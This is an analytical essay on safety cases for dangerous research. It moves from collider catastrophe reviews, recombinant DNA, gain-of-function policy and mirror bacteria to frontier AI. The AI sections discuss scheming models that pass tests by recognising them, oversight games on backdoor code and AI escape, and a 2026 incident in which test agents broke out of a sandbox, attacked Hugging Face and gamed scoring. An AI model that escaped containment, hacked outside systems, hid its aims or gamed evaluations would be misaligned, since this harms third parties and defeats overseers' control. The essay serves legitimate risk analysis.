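The reviewers' figures were upper limits, not estimates, and Kent agrees that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. But he understood that the government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper. Brookhaven also had a reason to hurry. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

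CERN later faced the same questions over its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Wilczek had argued that accelerators of the time could not produce black holes, but string theorists had since undermined his assumptions, so the LHC's reviewers had to argue that any black hole would be harmless. CERN's managers commissioned the main review from five physicists, four of whom worked in CERN's theory division.

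Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that the Earth had survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They estimated that more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays had hit the planet with at least the LHC's energy, and compared this with about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has survived the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

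They then considered whether slow black holes might behave differently from fast ones. Theory predicts that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, though nobody has observed this directly. If they did not evaporate and had an electric charge, the ones that cosmic rays produce would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they had no charge, they would have passed through the Earth but stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are much denser. These stars still exist, so either such black holes do not exist or they grow too slowly to matter.

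The LHC's reviewers had better evidence about strangelets than the Brookhaven reviewers. Under the method that Dar and his co-authors used for RHIC, the safety margin for the LHC's heavy-ion experiment was about 50,000 times smaller, which would have left an upper limit of roughly one in 1,000 on the probability of catastrophe. But by 2008 physicists had measurements from RHIC, which its builders had lacked when they started it. These measurements suggested that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets.

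CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, whose members came from outside the laboratory, endorsed the review. The committee advised CERN's governing council, so a negative report could probably have delayed the LHC. Members of the public had much less influence. Two men sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC, and a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2008 for lack of jurisdiction.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

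Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five LHC reviewers, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number can only be as reliable as the argument behind it. Three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument for safety is sound, then

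*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

A safety report normally gives only the risk if its argument is sound. The total risk is that figure times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A careful reader might think there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious mistake and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe. The total risk is then

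(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is about 1,000 times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second half of the sum. Other assumptions give very different results for the same report:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
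| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |

One chance in 1,000 of a serious mistake is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The RHIC paper by Dar and his co-authors needs about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American bomb designers predicted that the Castle Bravo test would release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

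The RHIC argument had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if collisions destroyed most planets, anyone considering the question would be living on one that had survived.

The hardest number to justify is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is harmless does not make it dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, their new limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the one it replaced. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what this number should be for a collider, but think anyone who relies on a very low one should argue for it. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and one such argument in 10,000 is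 flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Many physicists would put it far lower, but the 2008 review did not estimate it.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. When there is no plausible way for an act to cause a catastrophe, they say, not doing it seems equally likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out.

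Independent arguments reduce the problem considerably. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the first example then falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise the LHC reasoning about black holes because each part is supposed to hold even if the previous one fails. But Kent warns that such arguments are seldom fully independent, since the evidence from space also relies on theory. As another remedy, he proposed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that one team argue for safety and a second team try to prove it wrong.

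### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists paused experiments that they thought might be dangerous. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that common gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect laboratory workers and spread. Nobody knew how likely this was, and most of the biologists did not imagine anything as bad as extinction.

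In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other added DNA from animal viruses. The committee had no legal power, but researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next.

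They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and relaxed the rules over the following years as no evidence of harm appeared.

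The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments put the burden of proof on researchers before anyone had shown that the danger was real. But the same researchers set the safety standard and decided when they had met it. Senator Edward Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate because scientists alone had decided to impose and lift the pause. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, most without scientific training, considered the evidence. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which suggests that outside review does not have to end in a ban.

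### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations might let the natural virus start a pandemic. Critics feared the altered virus would escape and start one. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way.

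During the pause, the two sides published estimates of the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, defending his own laboratory's work, replied that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, mainly because Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's precautions would almost always work. Under the formula above, even a one-in-a-million chance that this assumption was wrong would add far more to the total risk than his own figure does.

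The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review such proposals before they received funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy. Reason (2025) complained that the deadlines for it had passed without result. The policy appeared in July 2026.

Under that policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. These are experiments that could have serious consequences for society by, for example, making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. If a proposal might fall into this category, the researcher and her institution must write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. An independent body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days. A researcher who fails to recognize and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

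This policy is closer to the strong duty than anything the physicists faced, because outsiders review the case before the work begins. But the reviewers only advise the funding agency, and the policy mostly doesn't cover institutions that take no federal money. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no single federal law governs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties.

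Even supporters of stricter rules dislike the policy's vague wording. Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter control, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers carry the burden of proof without knowing how much proof is enough, as with the export controls on Anthropic's model Fable.

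### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to detect it, because they recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not affect it.

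In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves but changed their minds after studying the risks, which makes their warning harder to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders with nothing to lose. They thought the technology to make such organisms was at least a decade away.

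The evidence is necessarily indirect, because nobody has ever seen a mirror bacterium. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the Russian-language site kz24.news, British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect cells. It is also unclear how anyone could meet the scientists' condition, because the most convincing test would be to build the organism, which the condition forbids. Researchers can still study individual mirror molecules, but they would learn little from them about how a living population would spread.

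Scientists lose relatively little by waiting to create mirror organisms, because chemists can still make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without creating anything that reproduces. The 2026 US policy also bars federal funding for mirror organisms. For privately funded work, the recommendation against creating them still depends on scientists' willingness to follow it.

### What AI developers lack

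Cosmic rays have repeatedly produced collisions similar to those in a collider, but no natural process resembles training a frontier model. The closest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, which millions of people have used without a catastrophe. Jaffe and colleagues argued similarly from experience that the laws of physics would not suddenly break down in conditions only slightly different from those already explored. An AI developer could make the same argument about a model slightly more capable than the last one. But a model too weak to escape human control offers little evidence about one strong enough to try, and nobody knows how small the difference between them might be.

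AI developers also have no settled theory that predicts what goals a model will acquire from a given course of training. Konopinski and his colleagues, by contrast, could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, and CERN's reviewers could check their assumptions against decades of experiments. In the flawed-argument formula, the chance of a flaw therefore matters more for AI than for colliders. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the yearly risk at one in ten million, but reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about one in 1,000. Lowering the developer's figure to one in a billion would barely change that total, but a second, independent argument that cut the chance of a flaw to 1% would lower it to about one in 10,000.

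The physicists' critics were arguing about tiny probabilities, so they were easy to accuse of exaggeration. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that a rule against small risks of enormous harm would prohibit almost anything, and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, since Compton was deciding about a single test in wartime. But a developer who defends AI by citing the colliders has to explain why a much larger risk deserves the same treatment.

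Asilomar is a more attractive precedent, because the researchers stopped voluntarily and then found a way to continue. But in 1974 only a small community could do the experiments, and most of its members worked at universities on public money and had hardly any products to sell. They could also describe in a sentence or two which experiments to postpone, and they could test their safeguard, weakened bacteria, in advance. Few companies can train a frontier model, so the number of people who would have to agree is not obviously larger. But those companies have investors and paying customers, and they have not yet found a comparable safeguard for highly capable models.

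## Can a convincing case be written for a system that does not yet exist?

An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, because she chooses every beam and knows how steel behaves. An AI developer chooses the data, computing power and training method, but training then sets billions of internal values that no one picks individually or fully understands. People learn what the model can do and how it behaves by testing it afterwards. If this is right, a developer cannot honestly argue, before training a model, that it will be safe, and a law requiring that argument would in effect ban the training.

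In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) argued that developers should have to supply evidence of safety, so that a model would not pass merely because outside testers had found nothing wrong. One reader soon objected that the most obvious meaning of the proposal was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The reader expected a government that did not want a ban to settle for a poor substitute, perhaps a 6,000-page document that only companies with compliance departments could produce, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

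Akash conceded much of this in a version of the post titled *Shifting the burden of proof*, writing that researchers could not say concretely what evidence would show a model to be safe beyond reasonable doubt. That version covers only finished models, not checks before training. A developer that can't prove a finished model is safe will find it even harder to prove that a planned one will be.

A convincing case is hard to write partly because nobody has agreed on what it must prove. A buyer can specify the load and temperature that a steel bar must withstand, and a laboratory can then test it. According to *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, safety audits of AI models check for many known kinds of failure, but without a fixed standard or a stated use. A regulator could set the standard, and a safety case already has to state the use.

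Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raises a more fundamental objection in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He reports finding no proof that people could safely control a superintelligent AI, and concludes that nobody should build one without such a proof. One of his arguments is that perfect control is impossible because an AI ordered to disobey will have disobeyed whether it carries out the order or ignores it. But a safety case only has to show that the probability of serious harm is low enough, not that control is perfect, and a system that ignored a nonsensical order might be quite safe.

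Yampolskiy's claim that people cannot predict the decisions of a much more intelligent system is harder to dismiss. A chess beginner can predict that a champion will beat her, but not with which moves. A safety case for a superintelligence would have to rule out strategies that no human has thought of.

### When a ban is the right answer

Yampolskiy wants developers to stop, so he doesn't see the impossibility of a safety case as an objection to requiring one. Akash also thought developers should err on the side of caution until they could devise tests that prove safety. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria accepted a similar result when they set a condition that nobody yet knows how to meet. If a developer can give no good reason to think that its system will not kill everyone, that is a reason not to build it.

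This reply works only if a safe system could meet the standard of proof. A regulator that demanded mathematical certainty would forbid harmless models, along with aircraft and medicines. Another reader of *Reframing the burden of proof* preferred "burden of evidence" for this reason, but expected that in practice a developer would report having spent a certain amount on looking for problems without finding any. That would repeat the mistake of treating a lack of known danger as safety. A workable duty has to require stronger evidence than a clean test report, but not a proof.

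### What a developer can know before training

British nuclear regulators ask for evidence in stages because some of it is not available at the start. An AI developer could similarly justify its plan before training, then add test results as training proceeds and evidence from real use later. Someone would also have to stop the training if the expected evidence did not arrive, because otherwise the early case would be only a promise of later evidence.

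Developers make some of the most important decisions early enough to justify them in advance. Feakins and colleagues mention, for example, removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They also want managers to consider the risks of a new design, such as one that performs better but reasons in a form that people can't read, before developing it. But they object to a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They want a single case that runs from the start of development until the developer retires the system.

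A developer can also forecast some results from smaller models. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast how accurately the model would predict text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was close, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. But the report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

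Dangerous abilities can seem to appear suddenly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of its attacks, because 0.8<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.01. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A developer that counted only completed attacks might be surprised by this rise, but could have seen it coming by measuring the separate steps. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring component tasks and easier versions of dangerous tasks.

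A forecast need not be very accurate if the margin of safety is wide. Suppose the best current model can carry out attacks that would take a human expert one hour, and a disastrous attack would take an expert 100 hours. If the developer predicts that its next model will manage three hours, the prediction can be wrong by a factor of 30 and the model will still be unable to carry out the disastrous attack. This is probably the most convincing argument a developer can make before training. But Anthropic admits that its models have broken into real systems during tests, so the margin for hacking has shrunk.

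No settled theory predicts a model's goals from its training, so a prior safety case can use much better evidence if it relies on the model's weakness rather than its good behaviour.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI model to a robber who might steal a diamond. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is too weak to steal it, because something is stopping him, because he is honest, or because somebody trustworthy vouches for its safety. They wrote mainly about finished models, so the last column of the table extends their scheme to the period before training.

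| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Evidence needed | What a developer can offer before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is a baby | The model fails at harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, even after training on them | Forecasts from smaller models, with a wide margin |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Neither the model nor its users can get around the safeguards | Trials of the safeguards on existing models |
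| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | The model behaves well wherever people can check, and there is good reason to expect this to continue | Experiments on how similar training shaped earlier models |
| Deference | The head of the security service says it is safe | AI advisers have shown that they are honest and have good judgement | The opinion of existing advisers |

To support an inability argument, testers use tasks that are safe to attempt. For example, they might ask a model to open an account on a website where people do small jobs for money, rather than let it try to spread across the internet. The model has to fail even after training on examples of people doing the task. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well when such training brings out everything a model can do, and that an advanced model might resist the training.

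Inability arguments are also useless for the systems that worry people most. Clymer and colleagues expect that AI able to do half of all mental work, measured by economic value, could probably also earn money online and pay for copies of itself, so a developer that wants to build such a system cannot argue that it will be too weak to be dangerous.

A control argument must show that safeguards around the model, such as monitoring, would work even if the model tried to defeat them.

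Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims will also behave well in tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer first argue that occasional, unrelated lapses would not add up to a catastrophe, and then rule out the other ways many models could misbehave together. The remaining danger is that the models are waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. To rule that out, the developer might study the reasoning the models write down, examine their internal workings, or show that its training method tends to remove such scheming.

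A reader brought a related point by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic into the forum debate. Hubinger had argued that checking a finished model for deception requires outwitting a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, but a good training method might prevent deception from arising. He feared that if regulators settled on outside tests of behaviour, developers would put their effort into passing those tests. Akash replied that regulators should also accept evidence about training, and thought that an argument strong enough to remove reasonable doubt would probably need such evidence.

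Some useful evidence may be available before a system is trained. A developer could show that its method had produced honest models before, and that its researchers could find dishonest models that an auditor had planted among them. Both results would come from other models, though, and a more capable model might respond differently to the same training.

A deference argument seems well suited to a planned system because the AI advisers it relies on would already exist. But the developer would first need a convincing trustworthiness argument for those advisers, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought AI systems were far from credible enough. Clymer and colleagues also rated 16 specific arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

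### How many tests would be enough?

Testing is the most familiar way to support these arguments, but it takes a very large number of trials when failures are rare. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. A company can easily run three million short conversations. But if each trial is a week's work by an AI agent, three million trials take more than 57,000 years of total running time, however many copies share the work.

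Even a failure rate of one in a million could be much too high, because a billion uses of the model would produce about 1,000 failures. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the rate would have to be below one in 100 billion, and showing that would take 300 billion trials. Clymer and colleagues consider this sort of calculation too simple for an AI takeover, because a developer that noticed a failed attempt would respond before the next one, though this helps only if early attempts fail and somebody notices them.

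The problem is older than modern AI. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no other evidence about it should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. They concluded that testing alone could not support the extremely low failure rates that some industries wanted to claim for software.

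Carmakers reduce the amount of testing they need by adding backups, which help for the same reason that independent safety arguments help for a collider. If a car has two separate brake systems, engineers can test each one a few thousand times instead of testing the car millions of times, as long as no single fault can disable both.

Several AI models could check one another in a similar way. But models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and one clever message might fool them all. A developer would have to list every cause of joint failure and show that each is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as only moderately strong, because it is hard to know whether the list is complete.

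### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. That assumption can fail badly, as it did when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

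Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real opportunities but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. It will misbehave in one test in 10,000. A developer that runs 3,000 tests has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If it sees none, it would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, when the real rate is ten times that limit. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident without making the estimate much more accurate.

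*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. The study showed that models could recognise many tests when asked, but it did not show that they used this knowledge to behave differently.

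OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against scheming. Feakins and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of risk reduction, because the training cut scheming from over 10% of cases to under 1%. But the researchers also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested, and they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests.

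Anthropic's warning to investors shows that developers had not solved the problem by 2026. A developer that promises in a prior safety case to test the model later should therefore explain why those tests will still be informative. The developer could make the tests more realistic, or use evidence that does not depend on the model's choices, such as an examination of its internal workings.

### The Compton constant

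Some researchers have tried to directly calculate the chance of losing control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies a way people might control very capable AI, in which a weaker, trusted model supervises a stronger one. If the supervision succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one.

They set models against each other in four games. In each game, one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. From the results they gave every model an Elo rating for each role, a measure borrowed from chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

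1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

An opponent with a 400-point advantage wins about ten times out of 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by ratings based on public votes. They used the trend to estimate what would happen if the final model's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated chance of success |
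|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks. The estimates already assume the best number of steps between the weakest and strongest model. Extra steps help if the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. It has an even chance against an opponent 400 points stronger overall. With an intermediate model between them, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. Without the 400-point advantage, adding the intermediate model lowers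 the chance of success from 9% to 6%, because both steps have to work.

These success rates are far too low for a safety case, but they are weak evidence about real AI systems. Engels and colleagues told the models to play their parts, and a model that describes an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. More capable models were not noticeably better at escaping in the wargames. In the coding game, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but a working backdoor was no harder to detect. The method is still useful for a prior safety case because it uses existing models to estimate how well people could supervise one that nobody has trained yet.

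Engels and colleagues define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. They put Compton's own limit at three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's interview. They do not estimate the constant, but suggest that more realistic versions of their games could eventually be used to do so.

Like Häggström, they warn that the risk builds up if developers take it repeatedly. If the chance of losing control is *p* each time and the interval between attempts is *τ*, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

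*t* = *τ* × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

If developers took a 10% risk once a year, the cumulative risk would reach 50% after about six and a half years. At 1% a year, it would take about 69 years. A developer writing a prior case for a single model should therefore state how many similar models it expects to build.

### How much confidence does the argument deserve?

A safety case depends on several claims, and small doubts about each can add up. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and combining them. An inability argument with six claims, each 95% likely to be true if the others are, has about a 74% chance of being sound (0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.74). The remaining 26% is not the chance of catastrophe, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed, as with the collider arguments.

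It is less clear where the 95% should come from. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. They also suggested having several AI models estimate the probabilities and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. This would make the process easier to repeat, but the models might make the same mistakes.

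In 2017, the engineers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that the methods could give implausible results. Proponents had usually supported a method with an example in which it worked, not with an experiment. For now, a reviewer will probably learn more from the reasons for doubting each claim than from a single percentage for the whole argument.

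### When the case is only paperwork

Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod crash shows that a long and expensive safety case can fail to find a fatal hazard. The aircraft had been in service for more than 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed it was "safe anyway". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its work as complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Feakins and colleagues describe cases that merely confirm what everyone already believes as "paper safety", a term they trace to the review. An AI developer whose earlier models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about its next model.

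Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blamed the method as well as the people who use it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Like Haddon-Cave, she wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Her criticism applies strongly to a case made before the system is built, because there are no test results yet to contradict an optimistic argument.

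Clymer and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Outside experts would write a risk case against the system, with at least as much effort as the developer put into the safety case, and a regulator would hear both sides as if the model were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That is a fair point about the history, but using both could still help. Before training, the outside experts could challenge the developer's forecasts and ask what result would make it stop.

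Feakins and colleagues give an example of what they consider a better safety case. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two dangers: a model that hides its true aims, and a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, they divide the argument into what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every part.

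In their weapons example, the model learns dangerous facts because its training data contains them, and the data is too large for the developer to remove them all. The developer therefore uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and training on ratings can also teach the model to flatter people. A named person has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks or do more to reduce them.

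A reviewer could see from this record where the developer relied on each safeguard and why. Unlike most AI safety cases, the record would start before training. But the main claim includes no tolerable probability, and the example supports its claims with published research instead of tests on a particular model, so a reviewer could not use the example to decide whether a real system was safe. The example is easier to follow for weapons than for hidden aims, which Feakins and colleagues admit they can define with less certainty.

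### Will companies manage it in time?

Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, doubts that companies will make such cases if progress is fast. By a high-assurance safety case, he means an argument that outsiders can check and that shows a very low risk of existential catastrophe. If AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work within about four years, he estimates a less than 20% chance that a company will make such a case before using the AI.

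He gives two main reasons in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. A company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments, which he thinks no company is likely to achieve within four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, and he expects known methods to provide too little evidence for that. His forecast is one researcher's judgement, and a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally could overturn it. But almost two of the four years have passed, and companies still cannot rely on their models to behave in tests as they would elsewhere.

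Greenblatt would rather have companies report the evidence about their risks than argue that their models are safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, he worries that writing safety cases harms how researchers think. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so it should include the evidence he wants reported. They are right about good practice, but Nimrod's engineers failed to follow it even though their industry had long experience with safety cases.

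If Greenblatt's forecast is correct, the weak duty would let a company write honestly that it had no convincing case and then train the model anyway, while the strong duty would make it wait until it had one.

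## Before which step must the case be made: training, internal use or release?

The timing of the safety case determines what a developer may do before it has made a convincing one. If the case is due only before release, the developer can first train the model, test it and use it for its own work. Requiring the case before pretraining rules out all of these until the case is made. That can prevent more kinds of harm, but the developer will know far less about the model when it writes the case.

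### What can go wrong at each step

The table compares five steps. A model's weights are the internal values that training produces, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. A sandbox is a group of computers that the developer has tried to cut off from everything else.

| Step | Harm possible during the step | What the developer knows when it begins | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
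| Planning | None from the model | How earlier models turned out | Everything |
| Pretraining | Thieves could copy the weights | Forecasts from smaller models | It can delete its own copies, but not stolen ones |
| RL | The model could act outside its sandbox | Tests of the pretrained model | It can go back to an earlier version, but cannot reverse damage outside |
| Internal deployment | Staff could misuse the model, or the model could leak data or sabotage work | Tests of the trained model | It can withdraw access, but must then find whatever the model changed |
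| Release | Anyone with access could misuse the model | Tests and a record of internal use | It can shut off a model on its own computers, but cannot recall published weights |

During pretraining the model only predicts text and other data, so the main danger is theft. But choices made at this step matter for a long time, because the developer may build several later models on the same pretrained model.

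The model starts to act during reinforcement learning (RL). To teach it to write software or find security flaws, the developer lets it run programs, and a fault in the sandbox can then give it access to other people's computers. For a model that uses tools, the start of RL is the closest equivalent to the start of oil and gas production on an offshore platform.

Internal deployment gives the model more freedom. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's employees can let a model use more of the internet, the company's code and its internal systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* adds that researchers often work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and that a malicious employee could misuse these versions. The model may also write code for its successor, where a small act of sabotage would be hard to notice.

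Testing has no row of its own because developers test at almost every step. In July 2026 one of those tests harmed another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI ran versions of its model GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, along with a more capable, unreleased model. The agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Early accounts described them as looking for the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how it was scored.

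No one was hurt in the attack, but Dario Amodei argued that "a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The attack is weak evidence for that forecast, which is about more capable models, but it does show that agents can cooperate to break into a real company's systems when nobody has asked them to.

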